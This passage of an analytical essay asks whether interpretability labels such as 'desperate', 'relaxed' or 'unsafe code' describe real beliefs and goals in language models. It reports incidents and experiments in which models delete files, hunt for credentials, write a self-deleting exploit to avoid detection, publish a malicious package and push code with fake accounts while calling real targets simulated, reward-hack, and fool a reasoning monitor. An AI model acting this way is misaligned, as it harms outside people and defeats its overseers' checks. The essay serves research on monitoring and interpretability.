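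### An objection from affective science

Sofroniew and colleagues call their findings "functional emotions" and make no claim about feelings. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) distinguishes how an emotion feels, what causal role it plays, and how emotional states relate to one another. The emotion vectors relate to one another much as human emotions do. Their main axes of variation correlate with people's ratings of how pleasant and how intense emotions are, at 0.81 and 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since a simple analysis of the emotion words might give a similar result. The dispute is mostly about causal role.

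In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that emotions have two functions, which are to help a person interpret a situation, for example as a threat, and to reorganize how the person responds to it. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last for a while. They think Claude partly performs the first function. They doubt that it performs the second, because each pass through the network has a fixed structure and the vectors influence the output in the same way as any other feature of the context.

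Goldenberg and Gross also object to treating a consistent vector as the signature of an emotion. A meta-analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found that emotions such as fear do not consistently activate distinct brain regions, and in people, instances of fear can vary a good deal. They conclude that a fixed "fear" vector is more like a learned concept of fear.

The argument from variability is the weaker one. Each vector is an average over many stories, and an average can be computed however much the stories vary. Goldenberg and Gross also accept that a system need not be biological to have emotions, giving the example of a threatened group whose members together focus on the threat and decide faster. If emotions can take such different physical forms, a consistent pattern inside a model shouldn't count against the model having emotions just because brains lack one.

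Their point about reorganization is harder to answer. They would want to see sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the kinds of response a model gives. Each pass has a fixed structure, but a model can take many passes to think before it acts. Anthropic found that emotion vectors affect how often Mythos Preview does this, which is close to a change in decision speed. Nobody has shown that the effect persists as human fear does, and the local character of the vectors suggests that it might not.

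Goldenberg and Gross have good reason to resist the word "emotion", because it implies more about the underlying process than "belief" or "desire" does. But their objection doesn't change the steering results. If a learned concept of desperation makes a model more likely to cheat, it is still worth monitoring, and its label would still have predicted its effect correctly.

### When relaxed models do more damage

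The experiments on Mythos Preview are more of a problem for the labels. Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. The researchers cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue it many times, with and without steering.

Adding vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while adding vectors for "frustration", "paranoia", or personality traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" made them rarer. Without steering, readings for positive emotions were also higher, and readings for negative emotions lower, before destructive actions than at similar moments when the model stopped to think. Anthropic ran these tests on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, in which destructive actions were more of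 a problem, and believes they are much rarer in the final version.

"Cautious" and "perfectionist" have the effects their labels predict. The effect of "relaxed" is surprising because "calm" had made blackmail and cheating rarer in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic explains that positive emotions made the model less likely to stop and think before acting, and that thinking generally made it notice the risks. The researchers compare this to people in low moods, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act.

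The two sets of results may be compatible. In the blackmail scenario, the model is under pressure to do something drastic, and calm reduces that pressure. In the coding sessions, the problem is carelessness, and a relaxed person is more likely to delete a folder without checking its contents. But this explanation came after the results, and it would also have been easy to explain why calm made the model more careful, if it had.

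Researchers could test the explanation by making the model think before every action. If "relaxed" leads to destruction mainly by cutting deliberation short, it should have much less effect when the model is made to think. If it were just as harmful, the comparison with a careless person would be wrong, or at least incomplete.

### Two ways to stop a risky search

In another session, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model didn't have the signing credentials. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the filesystem for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading the memory.

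Amplifying this feature strongly suppressed the search, and so did subtracting it. If the feature were an inclination to write dangerous code, as one might assume, amplifying it should have made the model search harder. In the transcripts with the feature amplified, the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. With the feature subtracted, it never considered reading the memory and carried on by ordinary means.

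Anthropic's explanation is that the feature both represents a kind of action and marks it as bad. Slight amplification can make the risky idea more noticeable, and so make the model more likely to act on it, but strong amplification triggers a refusal. In some other settings, moderate amplification did increase misbehaviour before stronger amplification reduced it.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose the model takes a risky step only if it considers the step and then doesn't refuse:

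chance of acting = chance of considering it × (1 − chance of refusing)

With invented figures, suppressing the feature might give a misbehaviour rate of 0.1 × (1 − 0), or 10%. A normal level might give 0.6 × (1 − 0.1), or 54%, and a very high level 0.95 × (1 − 0.9), or about 10%. The two extremes give about the same rate for opposite reasons, so a researcher who recorded only the rate would miss what the feature does.

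The geometry of the features gives the account some independent support. The ten emotion vectors closest to the "unsafe and risky code" feature all represent intense, negative emotions. The closest three are "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine of 0.13 to the feature. That is small, but larger than the 0.014 or so typical of two random directions in 5,000 dimensions. Amplifying the feature therefore also raises the "disgusted" reading a little, which might be part of why the model refuses.

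The label alone could describe either a desire to do something unsafe or a judgement that something is unsafe. These results count against the first reading and fit the second. People can act against such a judgement when it is weak and other motives are strong, but they are less likely to do so when it dominates their thinking. The same ambiguity complicates the experiment in which amplifying deception and roleplay features made a model deny being conscious, because the amplification may have made the model more alert to deception instead of more deceptive.

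A label for a feature's effect, like a truth probe, may become inaccurate with further training. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. The experiments on credentials used an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

### Weakening the suspicion of a test

Beliefs are easier to test in one respect, because it is fairly clear how a belief about being watched should affect behaviour. For example, people who stop suspecting that an examiner is present may become less careful. In an earlier version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic weakened three directions related to awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. In automated audits, the model less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with harmful requests. Its rates of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation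 changed little.

One would expect this if the directions help to carry a belief that the situation is a test, and it agrees with the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted some blackmail once researchers removed words such as "fictional" from its workspace. In June 2026, Anthropic repeated the experiment on a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, with weaker steering and five control directions. Only the direction for behaving differently when observed both clearly reduced mentions of testing and clearly increased misbehaviour. Some control directions changed misbehaviour by similar amounts but did not consistently change how often the model mentioned tests.

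The evidence that the directions changed behaviour through the intended belief is modest, because they may also have had other effects. Anthropic notes that one of them may make the model more conversational and friendly, and a friendlier model might agree to more requests whether or not it suspects a test. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often noticed a problem in its reasoning and then went ahead anyway. It might have done this because it no longer expected anyone to check its work, or because its scruples had weakened for some other reason.

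### What would refute a label?

Anthropic explains its surprising results in terms of carelessness, temptation and guilt, which are also psychological ideas. A critic could reasonably object that this vocabulary can explain any result. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises this objection to the emotion labels. If negative emotions prevent destruction in one experiment and desperation leads to cheating in another, defenders can reply that different emotions have different effects, which makes their hypothesis hard to refute.

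Peiris suggests that the model represents types of situation, such as an agent having few options left, and responds in the way that usually follows in its training data. Emotion vectors would partly capture these representations because people describe situations in emotional language. That would explain why "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, have the same effect, because both may lead the model to represent a situation that calls for care.

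In another of Peiris's examples, Mythos Preview tried to prove something that had no proof. The "desperate" reading rose during its attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. People are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong, because emotions depend on how things seem to them. Satisfaction with a wrong answer is therefore compatible with the vectors tracking emotions, though Peiris finds it anomalous on that hypothesis. Desperation is also largely a sense of having run out of options, so the two hypotheses overlap more than Peiris allows.

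The emotion labels and Peiris's alternative lead to different predictions when a situation occurs without its usual emotion. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview covered up what it had done, to see whether they stay flat while features for concealment are active. Flat readings would show that a monitor based on emotions can miss dangerous behaviour, but not that "desperate" is the wrong label for the vector that increases cheating, since people can hide things calmly. Peiris's alternative would replace the emotion words but keep much of the vocabulary of beliefs and goals. It describes an agent "managing a known violation", which attributes knowledge and a purpose to the agent.

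The surprising results refute some specific predictions, such as that negative emotions generally make a model behave worse or that an "unsafe" feature makes it do unsafe things. They refine the vocabulary only if the new explanations predict something else; otherwise they just show how flexible the vocabulary is. The dual-role account does better on this test than the account of relaxed models, because it explains why the two ways of stopping the search looked so different in the transcripts.

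The label "desperate" would have failed if the vector had changed the model's wording but not its decisions, or if random directions of the same size had led to just as much blackmail and cheating. Researchers could also test the label by steering with the vector on coding tasks that have an easy honest solution. Desperate people have little reason to cheat when they don't need to, so if the vector increased cheating just as much on those tasks, "cheating" would be a better label. Similarly, if amplifying "unsafe and risky code" made the model refuse harmless requests as often as dangerous ones, the feature would be a general trigger for refusal rather than a judgement about risk.

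## Can internal evidence correct a belief or goal inferred from behaviour?

Representationalists expect internal evidence to sometimes overrule a plausible reading of behaviour, as with Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined hiring model that relies on race. Researchers have since looked inside real models in several cases where the behaviour was consistent with more than one account of what the model believed or wanted.

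### Wrong answers for a user who plans harm

When Gemma 3 gave wrong answers about viruses, it said it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied similar behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 129 two-choice questions and paired each with a statement that the user meant to do something harmful with the answer. The model got every question right without these statements and 48.1% right with them.

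That is 62 right answers and 67 wrong ones, about what guessing would produce. The score is compatible with at least three explanations. The statement about harm might have changed what the model took to be true. The model might have picked the right answer and then reported the other one, as a person withholding it would. Or the statement might have disrupted how the model picks an answer.

To test the first explanation, the researchers used a feature that is normally active on correct answers as a proxy for what the model believes. The harmful statements reduced its activity overall, but in about 93% of cases it was still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one. A changed belief could therefore explain only about nine of the 67 mistakes. The feature can't simply track whichever answer the model will give, because it stayed more active on the right answer when the model gave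 the wrong one.

The second explanation is that the model selects the right answer and then reverses it late in its computation. Certain attention heads normally carry the letter of the correct answer to the position where the model replies. If a later component reversed the choice, these heads should still have attended mainly to the right answer. They often attended to the wrong one, so the researchers ruled out this explanation.

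The evidence supported the third explanation, that features that detect harm interact with a feature labelled "refuse and redirect" and so reduce the heads' attention to the right answer. When the researchers intervened on this mechanism, accuracy rose to 93%. They describe the work as preliminary, but restoring most of the right answers is good evidence that they found the main cause.

The "refuse and redirect" feature interacted strongly with features for harmful phrases and hardly at all with features for correct answers. A mechanism for misleading the user would need to identify the right answer to avoid it, but this feature seems to respond to signs of harm. Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model openly offered a template for a legitimate one. When a question has only two options, the only alternative to the right answer is the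 wrong one. Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore give false answers by much the same process that leads it to offer an honest alternative elsewhere.

The corrected account still includes something like a belief, since the model represents the right answer while giving the wrong one. It replaces an intention to deceive with a tendency to avoid harm, which an interpretationist could reasonably call a goal. A behavioural test could distinguish these two explanations by adding a third option, "I would rather not answer". A model that is avoiding harm should usually choose that option, while a model that has the goal of misleading the user should keep choosing the wrong answer.

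The result also affects how much to trust a model's explanation of itself. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had explained its mistakes the way Gemma did, it would have described a deliberate choice that is hard to find in the mechanism. Gemma may work differently, so its explanation could still be right.

### An exploit that deleted itself

In the harmful-framing study, the researchers had only the model's answers to interpret. Anthropic describes an episode from the testing of Mythos Preview in which the model's output also included a reason. The model designed a self-deleting exploit, and its comment presented the deletion as a way to keep file comparisons clean, while the activation verbalizer's description mentioned avoiding detection.

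Programmers often remove temporary files so that a comparison between versions of a project shows only the changes that matter. But someone trying to hide an exploit would also want it to be missing from the comparison. The comment could therefore be true and still leave out the main reason.

The verbalizer's output contradicted the model's comment about its behaviour, but not the behaviour itself. An engineer who ignored the comment and saw only a self-deleting exploit would probably already suspect concealment. The verbalizer might have produced the same interpretation from activations that encoded only a self-deleting exploit. It doesn't always produce the more incriminating interpretation, though, since it described the workaround in the permissions-flag episode as legitimate.

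Wanting to tidy up and wanting to avoid detection are both goals, so internal evidence could decide between them without replacing goal attribution. Researchers could also compare the model's behaviour in other cases. A model that wants to tidy up should remove harmless temporary files as carefully as it removes the exploit, and should have no reason to omit the exploit from its final report. A model that wants to avoid detection should remove the exploit more carefully than the other files.

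### Did the models believe they were in a simulation?

The most thorough attempt to establish what a model believed followed real security incidents. Anthropic had given Claude models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve secret information. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open, and several models attacked systems belonging to outsiders. In its first report, in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude had acted under a false belief about its environment.

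In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew the July interpretation in a longer assessment and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

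The investigators compared several kinds of evidence about the Mythos 5 incident:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Reasoning during the incident | Treated 72% of the tool outputs as simulated and 1% as real, and ignored the question for the rest |
| Other copies of the model, shown each output on its own | Judged 79% of the outputs to be real |
| Answers to a question about real-world effects | Acknowledged possible effects about 88% of the time soon after the model committed to its plan, and almost never by the time it published the package |
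| The same kind of question, described as a private note | Raised acknowledgement from 13% to 27% |
| Template lens | Detected words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in matched text |
| Activation verbalizer | Described the environment as real during 44 of the 234 actions for which the model's text called it simulated |

The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Only the template lens and the verbalizer, among the instruments in the table, measure anything inside the model.

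The investigators also reran the incident from selected points with altered evidence. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, they added signs that the internet was real. This increased how often the model wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs.

This is strong evidence against the July interpretation. If the model attacked because it believed nobody real could be harmed, weakening that belief should have made it attack less. The model stopped using its original route only when the output contained an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

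However, the model's belief still mattered. The model seems to have needed only some possibility that the target was simulated, and it could find that possibility in almost any evidence. Similarly, a person who drives through a red light because the road is probably empty is acting on a belief about the road, but recklessly. Anthropic's revised account also combines biased reasoning with recklessness. It ascribes different beliefs and goals to the model than the earlier account did, but still uses them to explain the incident.

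The model may have kept going partly because its recent text was full of steps towards the same end, whatever it believed about the internet. It stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the investigators inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, but it stopped in 40% when three of its own turns separated the reminder from the action. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect.

#### What the internal evidence added

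Lindsey noted in December 2026 that incident investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking". In this investigation, the internal evidence supported the conclusion, but the conclusion rested mostly on other methods. Anthropic said that in practice it trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It called the internal results inconclusive on their own, but said they weakly suggested that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

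The verbalizer's descriptions are ambiguous. One describes the model as having confirmed a "real" Stripe checkout page, where customers pay by card. Someone testing software might call a page real because it works, without meaning that it belongs to an actual company outside the exercise. The figure of 44 in 234 would be more informative if compared with the rate in a similar exercise that really was simulated. If the verbalizer described working pages as real just as often there, the descriptions would not reveal a hidden doubt.

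Anthropic also applied the verbalizer to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 (about 4%), several descriptions of the same answer referred to rationalizing, for example "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was in fact writing an argument that it could continue, so the verbalizer may only have described the text. Someone honestly mistaken about the conclusion would write much the same argument.

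The template lens and the verbalizer only read activations, so an intervention would help to separate these possibilities. If researchers strengthened an internal state that represents the target as real, a model that relied on that state should become more cautious. If the model's statements changed but its actions didn't, strengthening the state would have had the same effect as altering the evidence in the reruns.

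#### Two other models and two other beliefs

The same investigation found a different pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. When asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time. In 75% of answers, it said it was authorized to enter the system.

The reruns showed which of these beliefs mattered. The model continued to interact with the company's systems in about 69% of runs in the original situation, and in 67% when a registration record showed that the business had existed for years. A notice prohibiting access lowered the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A direct instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. These results fit the explanation that the model attacked because it thought it was allowed to, not the explanation that it attacked because it thought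 the company was fictional. The investigators found this by changing the evidence and watching what the model did, much as Friedman and Duede recommend.

An internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It later recognized a real company and stopped. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when the investigators began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never stopped when they began it with a statement that the environment was simulated.

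This model's conclusion about its environment therefore seems to have influenced its actions more than Mythos 5's did. Its evidence-gathering was still biased. Other copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence to be real, compared with 31% in its original reasoning. When asked later, the model always admitted some bias.

The verbalizer also had a better control here, a set of responses in which the model acknowledged that its target was real and stopped. In 210 responses, the model was asked whether it would proceed if it knew the target was real, said no, and continued anyway. Investigators found a stable sign of rationalization in ten of these and no reliable sign in the control responses. But ten in 210 is a small share, and a model that stops has less to justify, so its text would contain fewer arguments for the verbalizer to describe.

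### How the UK AI Security Institute read Mythos 5

A separate incident occurred in cybersecurity tests for which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval.

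In August, AISI researchers did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later examined this for AISI by comparing what the model did with what it said when asked. Agents on long tasks often replace their earlier history with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include signs that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a fully simulated environment or asked it about the attack.

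After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even after 16 edits it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

This gap resembles the fragmented beliefs that some philosophers attribute to people. A representationalist might say that Mythos 5 had the right belief but failed to use it during the task, while an interpretationist might say that no single belief fits both its answers and its actions. The model's actions during the task are better than its answers for predicting an attack. Its answers would still help a developer who wanted to know whether it could recognize the harm at all.

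The two organizations agree that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased. AISI found that the model often inferred from a file of instructions for a coding assistant that the developer was an AI persona, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument AISI identified favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. If the model had merely been bad at weighing evidence, some of its mistakes should have favoured the opposite conclusion.

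Anthropic and Järviniemi and colleagues differ more in how they explain the gap between statements and behaviour. Anthropic used Mythos 5's internals to investigate whether it had doubts that it didn't express. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, which would explain the gap without a hidden belief. They found the gap in six of the seven models they compared, but when they asked only whether the developer was real, they found clear evidence of it in just three.

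XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a further disagreement, about why newer models behave better. Anthropic emphasizes improvements in training. Järviniemi and colleagues think Claude Opus 5.5 may have improved partly because it notices that someone may be testing its alignment. Both explanations could be true, and a test that the model is less likely to suspect would help measure how much each contributes.

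The disagreement also shows that a label such as "awareness of being tested" can cover beliefs with opposite effects on behaviour. A model may attack if it thinks, "This target is simulated, so attacking it is harmless", but hold back if it thinks, "Someone is checking whether I will attack". In both cases, the model believes that the scenario isn't what it seems. If a feature was active in both, researchers couldn't use it to tell whether the model was likely to attack.

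Anthropic and AISI have also arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to review the incidents. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to employees as well as transcripts, which could help with questions about training that nobody can answer from the model's text or activations alone.

### When the explanation is in the training data

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour by finding the training examples that taught it. Anthropic, for example, concluded that some of Mythos Preview's behaviour was best traced to specific training data. This kind of explanation shows how the model acquired a tendency and doesn't require a feature or a goal, either of which would explain what happened on a particular occasion.

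Evidence for one explanation can still make another more or less plausible. Suppose a model deletes temporary files because many of its training examples ended with that command. If it deletes them only in situations that resemble those examples, a goal of hiding its work would be a poor explanation. If it also finds new ways to remove evidence when deletion is impossible, the examples may have taught it that goal. Researchers who found the examples would still have to test which had happened.

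Anthropic looked for training that could have produced Mythos 5's biased reasoning. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, the model called reckless or dishonest behaviour acceptable because the environment was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. In one case, the model used a colleague's payment card and reasoned that this was fine in a sandbox.

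In training, Mythos 5 was right that the websites were fake. A system that has mostly encountered simulations has some reason to expect another, so it is more plausible that the model really expected one. This history doesn't explain why the model kept that expectation despite so much evidence against it. The behaviour also became less common as training went on, which suggests that training did not directly reward it. Anthropic found no single root cause.

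There is better evidence about what would have reduced the problem. Some training tasks contain a legitimate obstacle that makes success impossible, and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early tasks of this kind and another without them. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable.

The investigators later took a checkpoint from midway through training and trained it further on a larger set of these tasks. They scored each model's reasoning in simulated scenarios on a scale of 1 to 10, where higher scores meant more severe bias. The original checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the checkpoint trained on more of these tasks about 2.8. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the early tasks was a mistake.

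A developer can use this result without deciding whether Mythos 5 secretly doubted that it was in a simulation. But the new tasks also reward giving up an assigned objective when the only way to achieve it crosses a boundary, and it is natural to describe that behaviour in terms of goals. Anthropic designed the tasks with that description in mind, and the description correctly predicted the direction of the change.

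### What does a model "know" when it cheats?

The incidents also showed that reading a model's reasoning, including its stated beliefs, can make a monitor worse at recognizing what the model is doing. Anthropic tested an offline language-model monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

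The interpretability company Goodfire offers an alternative that reads activations. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studied three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of agent tasks. It found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, including cases where a model reasoned about hidden tests or copied a remembered solution when it had been told to solve the problem.

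The researchers computed a direction as the difference between average activations on simple, artificial examples of code. They looked for passages of internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described computer manufacturers designing machines to do well on a speed test instead of in normal use. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, and cheated by hiding information in the maps.

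Goodfire's claim that models "know" when they are reward hacking refers to this signal, which accompanies the behaviour and is associated with cheating, gaming a metric and avoiding detection. The passages are good evidence that the direction represents something more general than a coding trick, but they are all about someone else's cheating. To know that it is cheating, in the ordinary sense, the model must apply the concept to its own behaviour.

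That knowledge can be broken into parts. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses separate probes for a model's assessment of whether a solution does the task, its prediction of whether the solution will earn the reward, and its reasoning about exploits. The case that a model knows it is cheating is much stronger if it expects the grader to accept a solution that it judges to be incorrect. If it judges the solution to be correct, it might simply be mistaken.

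The paper reads the probes at the end of the prompt, before the model writes an answer, so that they can't merely be detecting an exploit in the model's own output. This timing also allows a comparison of how the model assesses hacks, honest solutions and ordinary failures. A probe that is active only for hacks would be closer to what Goodfire's title describes than one that is active for every unsuccessful solution, which would be detecting failure.

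An agent's written text supplies some of the same information. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, and examines 681 runs that two automated judges both classified as reward hacking. In 59.3% of them, the agent's text identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. The figure rises to 92.4% when it includes runs in which the agent discussed only related problems, such as whether its method would work on new data. A monitor that checks the text for awareness could therefore miss about two fifths of the hacks or fewer than a tenth, depending on how broadly awareness is defined.

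In 42.7% of the runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. It evidently represented how it was getting the score, but it didn't describe this as a problem in its text. Saying that the agent "knew" about the shortcut obscures this difference, because an agent can know that a pattern in the data reveals the answers without knowing that the user would object to its using them.

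Goodfire reports that its probes catch hacks that monitors of written reasoning miss, and that they work well beyond the data used to train them. The probes also need little enough extra computation to run in real time, because they use activations the model already computes, whereas using a second language model as a monitor means processing everything the first one writes. These practical advantages hold even if the probes detect the topic of cheating and not a belief about the model's own conduct. False alarms would also make up a smaller share of flags, because reward hacking was so common in Goodfire's tests. With the invented error rates used earlier for deception, about 98% of a detector's flags would be correct if half of the runs contained a hack.

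In a case like Mythos 5, a model's written argument can't persuade a probe the way it persuaded Anthropic's monitor. But if the model's internal states also represent the attack as a permitted move in an exercise, a probe for cheating might stay inactive for the same reason that the written reasoning looks innocent. Researchers could check by running such a probe on the incident transcript and comparing its flags with those of the monitor that saw only the actions.
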